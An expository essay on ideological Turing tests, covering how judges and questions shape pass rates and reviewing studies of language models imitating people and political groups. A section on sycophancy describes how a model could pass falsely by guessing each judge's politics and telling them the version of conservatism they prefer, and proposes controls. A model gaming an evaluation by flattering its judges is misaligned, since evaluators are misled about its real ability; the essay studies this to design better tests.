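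The 84% pass rate in Budapest was higher than the researchers expected. They had Christians in Pécs, a more traditional Hungarian city, judge the same dialogues, and the pass rate hardly changed, so the choice of judges did not explain the result. New games a year later gave 59%, and the researchers decided that the first result was an outlier, probably due to sampling and an immature method. In Trondheim the pass rate fell by 19 points on the second visit, and they could not return for a third. They gave more weight to the first Trondheim figure because it matched their expectations.

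Evans and colleagues concluded that their claim to have replicated the results "can be supported", and that statistics alone could not settle the matter. They counted a result as replicated if both visits fell in the same band: high (above 90%), medium (50 to 75%) or low (25% or less). By this standard, the results replicated in Cardiff, Helsinki and Rotterdam but not in Budapest or Trondheim. This modest success is somewhat weaker than it sounds, because the researchers drew the bands after seeing the data, and preferring the Trondheim figure that fits the theory assumes what the games were meant to test. They never repeated the games in Palermo and Wrocław, on which the main finding depends. In Palermo, each of the 189 imitators answered one of only six sets of questions.

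### How much depends on the questions

Six sets are too few because the questions can change the pass rate as much as the country does. In Granada, the Cardiff group compared questions from individuals with questions that groups of four had discussed first. New imitators answered both kinds, and each new judge read a mixture. When men posed as women, the pass rate was 68% with individuals' questions and 36% with groups' questions. When women posed as men, the rates were 84% and 57%. In games six months later, with groups only, the rates were 41% for men posing as women and 60% for women posing as men.

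Collins and colleagues think discussion lets people pool what they know and drop eccentric questions. The groups probably wrote the genuine answers too, so better questions may be only part of the explanation. Either way, the same population of imitators looks competent or incompetent depending on how the organisers prepared the test. The harder version is the right one for certifying a grader.

Judges can also be bad at asking questions without realizing it. In *The imitation game*, the journalist Matthew Reisz (2017) admits that after typing a few questions to a man and to a woman posing as a man, he "confidently came up with an answer which proved totally wrong".

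Similar pass rates can also come from different tests. When straight men posed as gay, the pass rate was 65% in Cardiff and 58% in Wrocław. But 59% of the judges' questions in Wrocław were about personal history, compared with 32% in Cardiff, where judges asked more about preferences and knowledge. Questions about sex made up 23% of those in Cardiff and 7% in Wrocław. An imitator who passed in one city might have failed on the other city's questions.

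When members of the group ask the questions, the imitator does not choose the topic, and the organisers do not need to know much about the group because the members decide what matters. Asking the questions live also allows follow-ups, which protect against memorised answers.

Live games are slow and expensive to run. Each takes an hour and yields only one final verdict, so organisers need many games, and small trials can mislead. *Imitation of life* (Reisz, 2011) reports that in early trials at Cardiff, straight students passed as gay much better than non-churchgoers passed as Christians. In the larger Cardiff games, the two pass rates were about the same. Each visit for the religion study took between 240 and 340 students, and with 200 dialogues a difference must be at least about 10 to 15 points to be statistically significant. The five-year project cost the European Research Council €2.26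 million, according to Cardiff University's *The Imitation Game* (2016).

Testing those students produced averages for groups, but certification concerns a single grader. Organisers could have one candidate answer twenty sets of questions, each written by a different group of adherents. A program could do this in minutes, though a person might need several days.

### From religion to politics

Much of the method would work unchanged for political traditions. Conservatives could write questions in groups, state their confidence and give reasons for their verdicts. Organisers could also run the game in both directions. Caplan's argument about economists' schooling is the kind of claim about immersion that these games test. If he is right, libertarian economists should pass as Keynesians more often than Keynesians pass as libertarians.

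The instructions to judges would have to change, however. Questions about experiences unique to a group are suitable for testing whether someone has lived as a Christian or a gay man. Conservative judges who asked such questions might bring up church suppers or a first hunting trip, which a grader need not know about. Judges in a political game should ask what follows from conservative principles in a particular case, and why.

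The distinction between language and practice is also less sharp in politics. Collins cannot build a detector as a physicist can, but much of what conservatives do as conservatives is argue, so an outsider who has mastered the arguments can already do much of what they do. However, people can check a physicist's answer against the world, and organisers have no such check for a disputed answer on the meat ban.

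## How the choice of judges changes the result

The result of an ideological Turing test depends on what the judges already believe about their tradition, unless there is an outside check on the answers. Even if judges must hold the view being imitated, organisers can choose very different people, and an imitator may convince some of them and not others.

### Who counts as an adherent

The simplest rule is to accept judges' own descriptions of what they believe. The blogger Leah Libresco, who ran tests on atheism and Christianity for several years from 2011, counted only self-declared atheists' votes when picking the winning atheists, and only self-declared Christians' votes when picking the winning Christians (*Returning to Turing Test Methodology*, 2012). Under this rule, the organiser doesn't have to decide who is a real Christian. But one of her writers claimed to be both a Christian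 and an atheist. In a comment on *Imitation is the Sincerest Form of Argument*, Libresco's later reflections on the contests, a reader asked whether judges are at fault for failing to recognise a self-declared member whom most members would call confused.

Judges chosen because they tick "conservative" on a survey know their own reasons and those of their friends. They may reject anything that sounds bookish, including arguments that conservative theorists have made for two centuries. Party voters are easier to verify, at least where voters register by party, but they know their politicians' current positions best. A Florida Republican who has heard only DeSantis discuss lab-grown meat might mistake the free-market case against the state's ban for a Democrat's argument. A South Dakota Republican, whose governor vetoed such a ban, probably would not make that mistake.

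Activists know the arguments on both sides and the current vocabulary, which makes them hard to fool. They also have the most at stake in who gets to use the tradition's label. An organiser for the ranchers' lobby and a fellow of a free-market think tank might each say that the other's statement isn't really conservative, even while knowing that a conservative wrote it.

Scholars of conservatism know the texts and the old quarrels, and can spot an argument that no conservative theorist would accept, but they are likely to reject sincere adherents who contradict the texts. Strictly, judges must be adherents, which rules out many of these scholars and all critics. Critics know the tradition's weak points and may be the first to notice an evasion, but they tend to doubt statements that are more reasonable than they expect, like the stranger who thought the young David Friedman was joking about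 Goldwater. Organisers can still use critics as a comparison group. If critics spot impostors as well as adherents do, being an adherent gave the judges no advantage. American partisans had no such advantage when they judged statements from their own party.

### The same material before different judges

Group membership gave judges a clear advantage in an experiment by Arsal and colleagues. Eight blind and eight sighted people described how they would cross a street at traffic lights, once as themselves and once posing as the other group. Three groups of judges then marked the 32 descriptions as genuine or imitated. One group was made up of mobility specialists, sighted professionals with an average of 13 years' experience teaching blind people to get around. The table gives each group's sensitivity (d′), where zero means the judges did no better than chance.

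| Judges | Telling blind people from sighted imitators | Telling sighted people from blind imitators |
|---|---|---|
| 46 blind people | 0.94 | 0.24 |
| 39 mobility specialists | 0.68 | 0.40 |
| 136 other sighted people | 0.44 | 0.67 |

A judge with a d′ of 0.94 would pick the real blind person from a pair about 75% of the time. The specialists' d′ corresponds to 68% and the other sighted judges' to 62%. The difference between these two groups was not statistically significant, but with only 39 specialists, the experiment could easily have missed a real difference.

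Blind judges could recognise details that sighted people rarely think of. One blind writer explained that cars going straight ahead in the nearest lane shield a pedestrian from cars turning left, while a sighted imitator wrote mostly about the beeping of the crossing signal. When blind judges correctly accepted a blind person's description, their reasons contained more comparisons than the sighted judges' reasons did. Arsal and colleagues took this as a sign that the blind judges were checking the description against their own experience. All the judges could also use length as a cruder clue, since the blind writers' descriptions averaged 338 words and the sighted imitations 184.

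The blind judges' advantage would not show in a count of how many imitations fooled each group. The published estimates imply that all three groups accepted roughly half of the sighted people's imitations. But the blind judges accepted about 80% of the blind people's descriptions, while the two sighted groups accepted around 70%.

Every blind person who goes out alone has to cross streets, so the blind judges shared a practice that the imitators lacked. Conservatives have no comparable practice to draw on when they think about lab-grown meat. That may be why belonging to the group helped judges in this experiment but not in the one with American partisans, so organisers have to test whether their judges have an advantage.

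Expert judges did surprisingly badly in a study of one philosopher, Daniel Dennett. In *Large Language Model of a Philosopher*, Schwitzgebel and colleagues (2023) trained GPT-3, a model newer ones have since overtaken, on 15 books and 269 articles by Dennett. Dennett and the model then answered the same ten questions. For each question, judges saw Dennett's answer alongside four from the model and had to pick his, so guessing would be right 20% of the time.

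The 98 ordinary participants, most of whom had never heard of Dennett, were right 24% of the time. The 302 readers of a philosophy blog scored 48%. The 25 experts, whom Dennett or the researcher Anna Strasser had nominated, scored 51%, although the researchers had expected at least 80%. Some knowledge of Dennett clearly helped, but extensive knowledge added little. About two-thirds of the experts had read over a thousand pages of his work, compared with 18% of the blog readers.

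Dennett's use of first names also raised the experts' score. In answering the two questions about the philosophers David Chalmers and Jerry Fodor, he called them "Dave" and "Jerry", while the model almost always used their surnames. The experts got these two questions right 80% and 76% of the time, but averaged 44% on the other eight.

Expertise may have been a handicap on one question. Asked whether anyone could build a robot with beliefs, Dennett replied that today's smart machines have none, because they can't act on them, and that the best way to make a robot with beliefs is still to have a baby. Only 5 of the 25 experts (20%) chose this answer, compared with 18 of 47 ordinary participants (38%). Eleven experts chose a model-generated answer that some existing robots might already have beliefs. That answer fits Dennett's early work, which many readers took as an invitation to ascribe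 beliefs to machines generously, so the experts' knowledge of his work may have misled them. Dennett later said he wished he had added a sentence to his own answer. The numbers are small, and the ordinary participants had a slightly different task, which was to find the answer by a human philosopher.

If the judges are scholars, a conservative who sincerely defends the meat ban on grounds that conflict with the canonical texts may lose to a model that has learned those texts well. That result is a mistake if the organisers want to test knowledge of what conservatives think today, but not if they want to test knowledge of the texts.

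Changing the judges can even change whether the real person or an imitation wins. *Individual Turing Test* (Guo, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) used ten years of one volunteer's private messages to build five imitations of the volunteer with a small language model. Judges saw the volunteer's real reply to a question mixed in with five imitated replies, and ranked all six by how likely the volunteer was to have written them. Seven people who had been friends with the volunteer for at least three years ranked the real replies first most often, significantly ahead of the best imitation (p = 0.006). Five strangers who had only a short profile of the volunteer significantly preferred one of the imitations to the real replies (p = 0.00000005).

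The system that strangers liked best looked up relevant old messages and gave them to a model that had no other training on the volunteer's writing. Imitations of this kind did worst among acquaintances, who preferred systems that had also learned the volunteer's style. When asked about big cities and small ones, the volunteer replied briefly that big cities let you meet all kinds of people. The strangers' preferred system also leaned towards big cities, but added that the quiet of a small town was sometimes appealing. A stranger has no reason to doubt such a balanced answer. Similarly, someone outside the conservative tradition might prefer a measured account of it that no conservative would give.

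These results come from one volunteer and twelve judges, and the significance tests treat repeated rankings by the same few people as independent. Knowing someone also doesn't guarantee that a judge can tell them from an imitation. *Who are you?* (Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues, 2026) ran a live version in which friends and colleagues of one of the researchers chatted with both that researcher and a model imitating the researcher. They identified the real person in 13 of 20 rounds, which is not significantly better than guessing.

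### Volunteer judges on blogs

Bloggers have run most of the tests that come closest to Caplan's proposal, and their judges were whoever chose to take part. In Libresco's contests, each writer answered a set of questions twice, once honestly and once as someone on the other side. *Christian Round Winners* gives her results for the Christian half of the 2011 contest, including votes from 93 Christians and 85 atheists on the same 15 entries. The table shows the share of each group that thought a writer was Christian, with averages calculated from her figures.

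| Writer | Christian judges | Atheist judges |
|---|---|---|
| Kat (Christian) | 76% | 47% |
| Jeannine (Christian) | 30% | 53% |
| Libresco (then an atheist) | 78% | 74% |
| Peter (atheist) | 23% | 48% |
| Alex (both, by self-description) | 43% | 66% |
| Average of the 8 Christians | 58.5% | 52.9% |
| Average of the 6 atheists | 49.3% | 55.2% |

The Christian judges rated real Christians about 9 points above the impostors, while the atheist judges rated them 2 points below. This suggests that being Christian helped judges recognize real Christians, but the writers differed so much that 14 are too few to establish this. The Christian judges also had firmer opinions, with verdicts ranging from 23% to 78%, compared with 40% to 74% for the atheist judges. They correctly doubted that Peter was a Christian, but they also doubted Jeannine, who was one. In the atheist half of the same contest, the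 two groups of judges mostly agreed.

Members can misjudge impostors even if they know their own side well, because they also have to guess what outsiders can't fake. One Catholic won easily when posing as an atheist after mentioning the webcomic SMBC, which many atheist judges wrongly thought no Christian would enjoy. Caplan, who also voted in 2011, wrote on Econlib that he took references to obscure atheist authors as a sign of a real atheist, and long discussions of the problem of evil as a sign of a disguised Christian. He had rarely heard atheists emphasize that problem. He was never more than 80% sure, and suspected that Libresco had recruited unusually sophisticated Christians.

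Real adherents had more trouble in 2012. Libresco reported that three sincere Christians came top in that year's Christian half, each believed by 85% to 88% of Christian judges. The two most successful atheists got 68% and 60%, but two other sincere Christians got only 35% and 21%. Libresco wondered whether those two scored low because her Christian readers tended to be fairly conservative. A reader of her later reflections recalled a liberal Christian who complained that her honest answer had done badly because people associated liberalism with atheism.

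If honest writers expect this, they may write what a typical Christian would say instead of what they believe. The same reader pointed out that impostors would then only have to imitate a Christian who was imitating the stereotype. Libresco replied that she had told the writers to be honest, but another reader thought honest writers still had plenty of choice in what to say. Of two true things someone could say about their own atheism, one may sound much more atheist than the other.

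Judges who know that some entries are fake tend to look for reasons to disbelieve them. People don't usually question a stranger who says she is a Christian, but in a contest they treat an unusual opinion or a thin answer as evidence of fraud. According to *Atheist Round Winners* (2013), only 6 of the 11 entries in the atheist half of the 2013 contest persuaded more than half of the atheist judges. In the Christian half, all but three entries persuaded more than half of the Christian judges. Two Catholics came first among the supposed atheists, ahead of all five real ones. But Mastroianni's paid readers also knew about the fakes and still leaned towards believing people, so the contest's judges may have been suspicious partly because they were volunteers who enjoy hunting for impostors.

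Volunteers also differ from other members of their group in ways the organiser can't control. In 2011 the political blogger Andrew Sullivan linked to Libresco's test, and the physicist Sean Carroll sent his readers to vote in it with *The Atheism/Religion Turing Test*. In 2012 the number of judges from each side depended mainly on how many atheist and Christian bloggers promoted the contest. Each entry had its own survey that year, and participation fell steeply over the series as readers tired. The two sincere Christians whom the judges disbelieved wrote entries eleven and twelve, so probably only the most persistent readers judged them.

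The questions also affect the result. Libresco's first set focused on standards of proof and, according to her *2012 Ideological Turing Test*, rewarded Christians who wrote as "boring" atheists. Her second set covered trust, authority and aesthetics, and drew more varied answers. Several atheist contestants accused one another of being fakes or wrong. The better questions exposed divisions among atheists, which made it harder for them to recognise each other.

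A politically divided group of judges raises the same difficulty. In 2016 Ozy Brennan, in *Intellectual Turing Test*, invited supporters and opponents of the online social justice movement to write as each other, and claimed a good balance of readers from both sides. A contestant who blogs as Ampersand calculated in *Intellectual Turing Test Results* that 8 of the 9 supporters persuaded at least half of the readers that they were opponents, but only 3 of the 8 opponents passed as supporters. Supporters scored 61.6% on average and opponents 48.6%.

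The supporters may have understood the opponents better, but some readers objected that opponents of social justice include everyone from disillusioned allies to the far right, so almost anything could pass as a sincere opponent's view. Another reader replied that everyone thinks their enemies are unified and their allies diverse. Average scores for the real opponents' entries would help to settle this, because judges who believe almost anything from an opponent should also believe almost every real one. Ampersand gave no averages for the real entries and no breakdown by the judges' side. Ampersand's own honest entry tied for least convincing among those by real supporters, perhaps because it was too short, while Ampersand's imitation of an opponent came second with 75%.

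### The arithmetic of a divided panel

Variety makes a tradition easier to imitate only if its members tolerate each other's views, or don't know them well enough to object. When a tradition has two wings that reject each other's views, the size of each wing can decide the result. Suppose market-minded conservatives oppose the ban on lab-grown meat and traditionalists support it. Suppose also that judges call 80% of the statements from their own wing genuine and 30% of those from the other, and that market-minded conservatives make up 80% of both the judges and the genuine writers.

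An imitator who reproduces the market-minded case perfectly then scores

0.8 × 80% + 0.2 × 30% = 70%

The same panel accepts only 40% of traditionalist statements, whether real or imitated. One-fifth of the genuine statements are traditionalist, and the panel accepts 70% of the rest, so the baseline for real conservatives is 64%. An imitator who never writes as a traditionalist scores 70%, beating the real conservatives by 6 points. An imitator who wrote both kinds of statement in their true proportions would score 64%.

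| Market-minded share of judges and genuine writers | Market-minded imitation | Traditionalist imitation | Genuine baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 70% | 40% | 64% |
| 50% | 55% | 55% | 55% |
| 20% | 40% | 70% | 64% |

If only 20% of the judges and writers are market-minded, the text that scored 70% scores 40%. With a 10-point margin, the same text passes with the first panel and falls well short with the second.

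In general, the gap between a perfect market-minded imitation and the baseline is

(1 − w)(2q − 1)(a − b)

where w is the market-minded share of genuine writers, q is the market-minded share of judges, and a and b are the rates at which judges accept their own wing and the other one. The gap disappears if the panel is evenly split, or if judges accept both wings equally. Organisers can therefore estimate the danger in advance by showing judges real statements from both wings. The rates of 80% and 30% are invented, but Libresco's Christian judges in 2012 treated sincere Christians just as unequally.

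### Remedies and the choices they hide

Drawing judges and genuine writers from the same population prevents the worst accidental mismatches between them. Suppose 80% of the judges are market-minded, but the organiser recruits genuine writers through ranching groups and 80% of them are traditionalists. The baseline falls to 46%, and a market-minded imitator beats it by 24 points. Recruiting both groups from one population reduces the lead to 6 points but cannot remove it. Shared recruitment also makes today's adherents the standard for their own tradition. If most of them are wrong about what its theorists held, an imitator can repeat the error without scoring worse.

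Organisers can also state which population the judges represent and draw the panel to match, for example with quotas based on a national survey of self-described conservatives. Readers would then know whose verdict they were getting. But this method gives everyone who now identifies with a tradition an equal say in what it means. Traditionalists would be outvoted, even if their arguments had a longer history. A panel of Republican voters or magazine subscribers might have a different majority, and no statistical method can determine which population is the right one.

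Organisers can correct for the panel's mix of judges by splitting the results by faction and comparing each imitation with genuine statements from the same wing. Market-minded judges accept 80% of market-minded imitations and traditionalist judges accept 30%, but each group accepts genuine market-minded statements at the same rate as the imitations. A perfect imitation therefore shows no gap, whatever the mix of judges. Organisers can also see which wing a candidate can't imitate. This is probably the most useful remedy, but somebody has to draw up the list of factions, and that person decides which views count as conservative. The South Dakota cattlemen who opposed the ban don't fit neatly into either wing. And once a faction has its own baseline, an imitator can pass by sounding exactly like its members, even if they are a few hundred people who want an established church.

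Some organisers might require a minimum score from every faction. If each statement needed 50% from both wings, the market-minded imitation would fail with 30% from the traditionalists, and so would most sincere conservatives. A bland sentence about weighing freedom against tradition might pass with 60% from each wing. A better rule would apply the minimum to the imitator, who would write some statements as a market-minded conservative and others as a traditionalist. Each wing would judge the statements written in its own voice against its own baseline. This gives a small faction the same veto as a large one. That seems right for a grader who must score answers from both wings, but it is harder to justify for a model that only has to report what most conservatives think.

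Scholars could sit alongside lay adherents, but organisers shouldn't pool their votes, because a pooled score hides which group prevailed when they disagree about a statement. Experts on Dennett had trouble recognising his answers, and mobility specialists were not clearly better than other sighted people at recognising blind participants. Scholars are more useful for judging whether an argument follows from the tradition's texts, while lay adherents can say whether one of their own might make it. The choice of who has the final word therefore determines whether conservatism is defined by its texts or by what conservatives currently believe. An organiser can publish both verdicts, but has to choose between them before issuing a certificate.

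## Tests of language models writing as adherents

Researchers have often tested whether language models sound human, less often whether they sound like a particular speaker or group, and hardly at all whether their accounts of a political tradition are correct. These tests measure different things, since a model can pass for a human without passing for a conservative, and can pass for a conservative while getting conservatism wrong.

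### Sounding human

Judges chose GPT-4.5 over the real person in 73% of Jones and Bergen's conversations, largely because it was playing a character, an introverted young person who knew internet slang. *Modern AI is often judged to be more human than actual humans* (Dolan, 2026) reports that the figure fell to 36% when the researchers told GPT-4.5 only that it was taking part in a Turing test. Longer conversations did not help judges much. In a later experiment with 205 new participants and fifteen-minute conversations, people chose GPT-5, again playing a character, over the real person 59% of the time, compared with 17% for ELIZA. Judges tended to guess that someone was human if they made small typing errors or did not know about a subject, and a model can do both without knowing anything about conservatism.

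Models can also imitate several people at once. In *The Collective Turing Test* (2025), participants who saw a real group discussion and a generated one picked the real one 61% of the time. They did worse when Llama 3 wrote the imitation than when GPT-4o did, perhaps because Meta had trained Llama 3 on social media conversations.

Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond pass or fail*, distinguish a failure of encoding, where the texts contain no differences to find, from a failure of readout, where judges miss differences that are there. They collected people's and models' answers to questions about short stories involving deception, irony or misunderstanding. More than 3,800 judges then read the answers in pairs, one by a person and one by a model. Their sensitivity (d′) in picking out the human answer was 1.10 when the other answer came from GPT-4 and 0.27 when it came from GPT-5.

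However, people had missed differences that were easy to measure. GPT-5 had a d′ of about 2 when it acted as the judge. A simple statistical program that used features such as length, punctuation and typing errors separated GPT-5's answers from people's with about 93% accuracy, compared with 98% for GPT-4's. Most of the useful clues were stylistic and have no bearing on whether a model represents conservatism faithfully.

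### More authentic than the original

Sounding like a particular speaker is harder to test, because judges need some idea of what that speaker would say. *LLM-impersonated debate contributions are more authentic, relevant and coherent than their original* (Herbold, Trautsch and colleagues, 2026) used answers from Question Time, a BBC programme on which politicians and other public figures take questions from an audience. The researchers gave GPT-4 Turbo a question and the first paragraph of a panellist's Wikipedia article, and told it to answer as that person in about 200 words. A representative sample of 948 Britons rated the real and imitated answers, and did not learn until the end that a model had written some of them.

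Participants rated the imitations as more authentic, relevant and coherent than the panellists' real answers. The researchers measured each difference on a scale where 0 means no difference and 1 means that every difference favoured the imitation. The difference in authenticity was 0.55 when participants saw one answer at a time, 0.28 when they saw both side by side, and 0.25 when they also read the speaker's biography. Participants showed some discernment, because they rated a real answer as less authentic when the researchers attributed it to a randomly chosen panellist.

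But participants rated about half of the imitations as different in content from the real answer, and only about a third as similar. The researchers examined 50 of the pairs rated as different. In 13 the model took a different position from the speaker, and in another 14 it answered a question that the speaker had dodged. They estimated that about 13% of all the imitations took a different position. With only 50 pairs, the true figure could be between about 8% and 19%, and it would be higher if the positions also differed in some of the pairs rated as similar.

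Judges in this experiment did not give higher authenticity ratings to imitations that matched the speaker's real answer more closely. The correlation was weak and negative (−0.16), so a high rating was no evidence that an imitation was accurate. Haimerl (2026) quotes one of the researchers, Annette Hautli-Janisz, warning that someone could use such imitations to misrepresent a speaker's views.

People rate authenticity by comparing an answer with what they expect the speaker to say. A model given a short biography tends to give the answer typical of people with that biography, but real people sometimes do something unexpected. For example, a model told only that Larry Rhoden is the Republican governor of a ranching state might well say that he signed a bill banning lab-grown meat. He vetoed it, but many readers would find the signing more believable. Similarly, Dennett's answer about robots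 lost to a model's answer that was closer to his early work.

If conservative judges find a model's statements more genuine than those of real conservatives, the model may therefore be matching their stereotype of a conservative. The Question Time result could also be due to the difference in format, since the panellists were speaking live on television while the model composed tidy paragraphs. Some participants commented that the panellists had no time to prepare. Organisers can separate the two explanations by giving genuine adherents as much time to write as they like and then editing all the statements into the same style. If the model still does better than the adherents, its content is probably too typical.

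The judges were also members of the public who did not necessarily support the politicians they rated. Conservative Party members might have noticed when a Conservative minister took the wrong position.

### Human impostors as a comparison

A model's score is easier to interpret if people attempt the same imitation. Wellyanto and colleagues first had ten groups of three friends play the Personal Imitation Game without a model. One friend questioned a second friend and a third who was pretending to be the second. The questioners identified the real person in 17 of 30 rounds, which is not significantly better than guessing.

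The researchers then had a model imitate one of them, using ten years of his messages, a personality test and a short autobiography. In ten rounds the researcher was absent, and his friends chose between the model and another friend imitating him. They chose the model 7 times. The real researcher beat the model in 13 of 20 rounds. The model may therefore have been more convincing than a friend but less convincing than the researcher, though the samples are too small to establish either. If people really could pick the researcher 65% of the time, an experiment would need about 85 independent rounds to have an 80% chance of showing that they weren't guessing.

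A political test could use the same comparison. Suppose conservative judges identify a model as the impostor 60% of the time and well-read liberals 70% of the time. The model would then be imitating conservatives better than the liberals do, although the 60% rate alone would suggest a poor imitation.

Several of the friends said that the model overdid the researcher's style, with too many emojis and the same greeting three times. One had called the researcher incompetent and became suspicious when the reply ignored the insult, because the real man would have pushed back. The researchers had instructed the model to stay on topic, which may have discouraged it from arguing. A model imitating a conservative could similarly mention "ordered liberty" in every answer but concede as soon as somebody challenges its position. Judges in a live test should therefore include a hostile question to see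 whether the model defends the view.

### Members' own words and outsiders' imitations

A model that writes as a conservative may have learned what conservatives say about themselves or what other people say about them. *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten* (Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson, 2024) examines this question for 16 social groups defined by race, gender, age or disability. The researchers collected answers from 3,200 participants, who were either members of a group or outsiders asked to speak about the group or as one of its members. Four models answered the same questions while writing as members of each group. The researchers used several similarity measures to test whether each model's answers were closer to the members' words or to the outsiders' imitations.

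On questions where identity is relevant, such as what someone thinks about immigration, models were significantly closer to outsiders in 32 of 48 comparisons when writing as a non-binary person, 27 when writing as a person with impaired vision, and 15 when writing as a white person. GPT-4, writing about immigration as a person with impaired vision, wrote that it could not fully see the images of crowds at the border. Blind people have the same reasons for their opinions as anyone else, though a sighted person might imagine that blindness shapes their views on immigration in this way.

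Wang and colleagues attribute this to the models' training text. People rarely state their identity when they write about something else, so a phrase such as "a blind person" often comes from a sighted author. Prompting the models with a name associated with a group, instead of the group's label, brought their answers somewhat closer to members' own words.

None of the 16 groups was political, and the models date from 2023. The explanation may apply less to conservatives, who often call themselves conservatives in print. But their opponents also write about them often, and a model trained on text from both sides could learn either side's portrayal of conservatives.

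Kang, Moon and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Binding of Language Model Virtual Personas*, asked models to answer surveys as Democrats or Republicans, including questions about what each party thinks of the other. Real partisans tend to overestimate how willing the other party is to undermine democracy, and an accurate imitation should reproduce such misperceptions as well as the partisan's own opinions. Models did this poorly when given only a list of personal details, such as age and party. They did much better when given a life story told through a long interview, which brought their answers up to 87% closer to the distribution of real responses.

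Organisers who only tell a model to "write as a conservative" may therefore underestimate what it can do. But a model given a life story imitates one conservative with one upbringing, and an accurate imitation of a Florida rancher does not show that the model can represent conservatism.

Kang and colleagues compared the models' answers with survey results and had no partisans read them. Nobody seems to have published a study in which partisans judge a language model's account of their own side, so the evidence on political traditions is indirect, and it is mixed. In *Examining Alignment of Large Language Models through Representative Heuristics* (2025), models placed the American parties on a scale from 1 to 7 and tended to show them as more polarised than human respondents did. *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* (2026) tested whether models reproduce the differences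 in how accurate liberals, moderates and conservatives find political headlines. GPT 5.2 came close to the human differences in both direction and size, but a Llama model showed no effect of ideology.

Voting records can be used to check a model's predictions without relying on anyone's impression of a group. *Benchmarking Gender and Political Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) tested how well models predicted the votes of members of the European Parliament. The models were most accurate for centrist and liberal groups. GPT-4o predicted the votes of Renew, a liberal group, with 88% accuracy even when it wasn't told the member's group. Naming the group improved accuracy most for parties at the extremes. A model might therefore pass as a centrist and fail as a traditionalist, so organisers can't assume that a result for one tradition applies to another.

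Even accurate statements can give a poor picture of a tradition if they are all the same. Wang and colleagues call this flattening, and expect it because developers train models to produce likely text, which leaves out less common opinions within a group. *Argument Collapse* (2026) compared human and model essays on 195 debates from the New York Times. Among the human writers, 65% of main arguments were unique within their debate, compared with 3% for models from several companies. Most of the models' arguments also appeared in the human essays.

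### How sycophancy can produce a false pass

A sycophantic model can pass by giving each judge the version of the tradition that the judge prefers. Take again the panel split evenly between market-minded conservatives and traditionalists, where real conservatives score 55%. Suppose the model is a mediocre imitator, and judges accept 65% of its statements in their own wing's voice and 20% of those in the other's. If it knows nothing about the judges, it scores 42.5% and fails. If it can guess a judge's wing correctly 80% of the time, it scores

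0.8 × 65% + 0.2 × 20% = 56%

and passes, even though it imitates each wing worse than real conservatives do.

Judges' choice of words can reveal their political views. In *Framing the Narrative*, Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) tested whether a political question's wording changes a model's answer, a tendency they call ideological mimicry. They asked ten models about ten political topics in the United States, Britain and Australia, using pairs of questions that differed only in terms associated with one side, such as "undocumented migrants" and "illegal immigrants". Changing the terms reversed which side the model supported in 16.9% of comparisons for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and in 4.2% for closed models, which people can use only through a company's service.

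These averages combine very different rates. Reversals were more common when models chose from a list of answers than when they wrote freely (24.0% against 9.8% for the open-weight models). On multiple-choice questions, GPT-6 Luna reversed its position in 20.9% of comparisons, while the other two closed models did so in less than 1%. The figure for free writing is uncertain because it ranged from 7.8% to 20.5% depending on which program scored the answers.

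The models also gave more liberal answers to a user described as liberal and more conservative answers to one described as conservative. The difference was between 0.6 and 1.5 points on a five-point scale. Describing the user's race, gender, age or education had little effect.

Macmillan-Scott and colleagues measured the models' own positions, and a model told to write as a conservative might be steadier. But it could still mimic the judge by choosing which wing of conservatism to represent. It could give the traditionalist answer to a judge who asks about "petri-dish meat", which sounds like Ron DeSantis, and the free-market answer to one who asks about "cultivated meat", which sounds like Reason magazine.

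Earlier questions in a conversation can also reveal a judge's politics. In *Political Plasticity*, Bianchi, Tiscornia and colleagues (2026) tried to move models to the left or right. Standing instructions to take a left-wing or right-wing position usually had little effect, although some models, including two small versions of GPT-5, responded strongly. Showing the model a few political questions with left-wing or right-wing answers worked better, especially with larger and newer models. A judge in a live test may have given the model similar clues by the fourth question.

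### Controls for sycophancy

Organisers can prevent much of this by hiding the judges' politics from the model. They can collect questions from the panel, rewrite them in neutral terms and put each one to the model in a new conversation, with no information about who asked it. This makes it harder to ask follow-up questions, but a go-between can rewrite each one before passing it on.

Organisers should also check that the precautions worked. They can ask the model to answer the same question as a traditionalist several times, saying in one version that the user is a rancher, in another that the user subscribes to a free-market magazine, and in a third nothing about the user. The model's position shouldn't change between versions. Its answers will vary somewhat even when the prompt is identical, so organisers need to repeat the version without clues to measure this variation.

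Reversing the question is another useful check. If a model predicts that a conservative would oppose banning lab-grown meat, it should also predict that the same conservative would allow the meat to be sold. When Bianchi and colleagues reworded questions so that "yes" stood for the less liberal answer, most models shifted in unexpected ways.

Even if organisers hide the judges' politics, the instruction to write as a conservative suggests that conservatives will read the result, so the model may write what conservatives in general like to hear. To detect this, organisers need cases where the tradition leads to conclusions its adherents dislike. A traditionalist who wants to ban lab-grown meat to protect family ranches might also have to support limits on the giant feedlots that drive small ranches out of business. A market-minded conservative who opposes the ban because government shouldn't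 choose winners might also have to oppose subsidies for ranchers. Many conservatives would reject one or both of these conclusions.

Neither the deception criterion nor the agreement criterion works well for such cases, since judges may reject a faithful answer because they dislike it. Organisers should instead ask judges whether the conclusion follows from the principles, and put the same question to a few scholars of the tradition. Organisers also need answers from real adherents for comparison. Some conservatives will accept the unwelcome conclusion, and others will explain why feedlots are different. A model can faithfully do either, but it shouldn't abandon a principle without giving a reason once it becomes awkward.

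### Judges who suspect a machine

Judges may also mark a statement down because they think a machine wrote it. *A moral Turing test* (Garcia, Qian and Palminteri, 2026), a study by researchers at Google DeepMind and two universities, collected answers to moral dilemmas from people and models, each with a short justification. Other participants guessed whether a person or a model had written each answer and said whether they agreed with it. They identified the source correctly 64% of the time with one model from the GPT-3.5 family and 71% of the time with a newer model.

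Participants agreed less with answers they believed a model had written, whether or not that belief was correct. They had no overall preference for answers that people had actually written. In the most distressing dilemmas, such as whether to push one man off a bridge to save five, they agreed more with the models' answers than with people's, but tended to attribute the answers they liked to people. Shortening one model's answers and adding typing errors reduced correct guesses about authorship to below 60%, but participants still agreed less with answers they thought a model had written.

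The researchers didn't label the answers as human or AI, so participants may have disagreed with an answer because they thought a machine wrote it, or decided that a machine wrote it because they disagreed. An experiment that labels the same text "human" for some readers and "AI" for others would separate these explanations.

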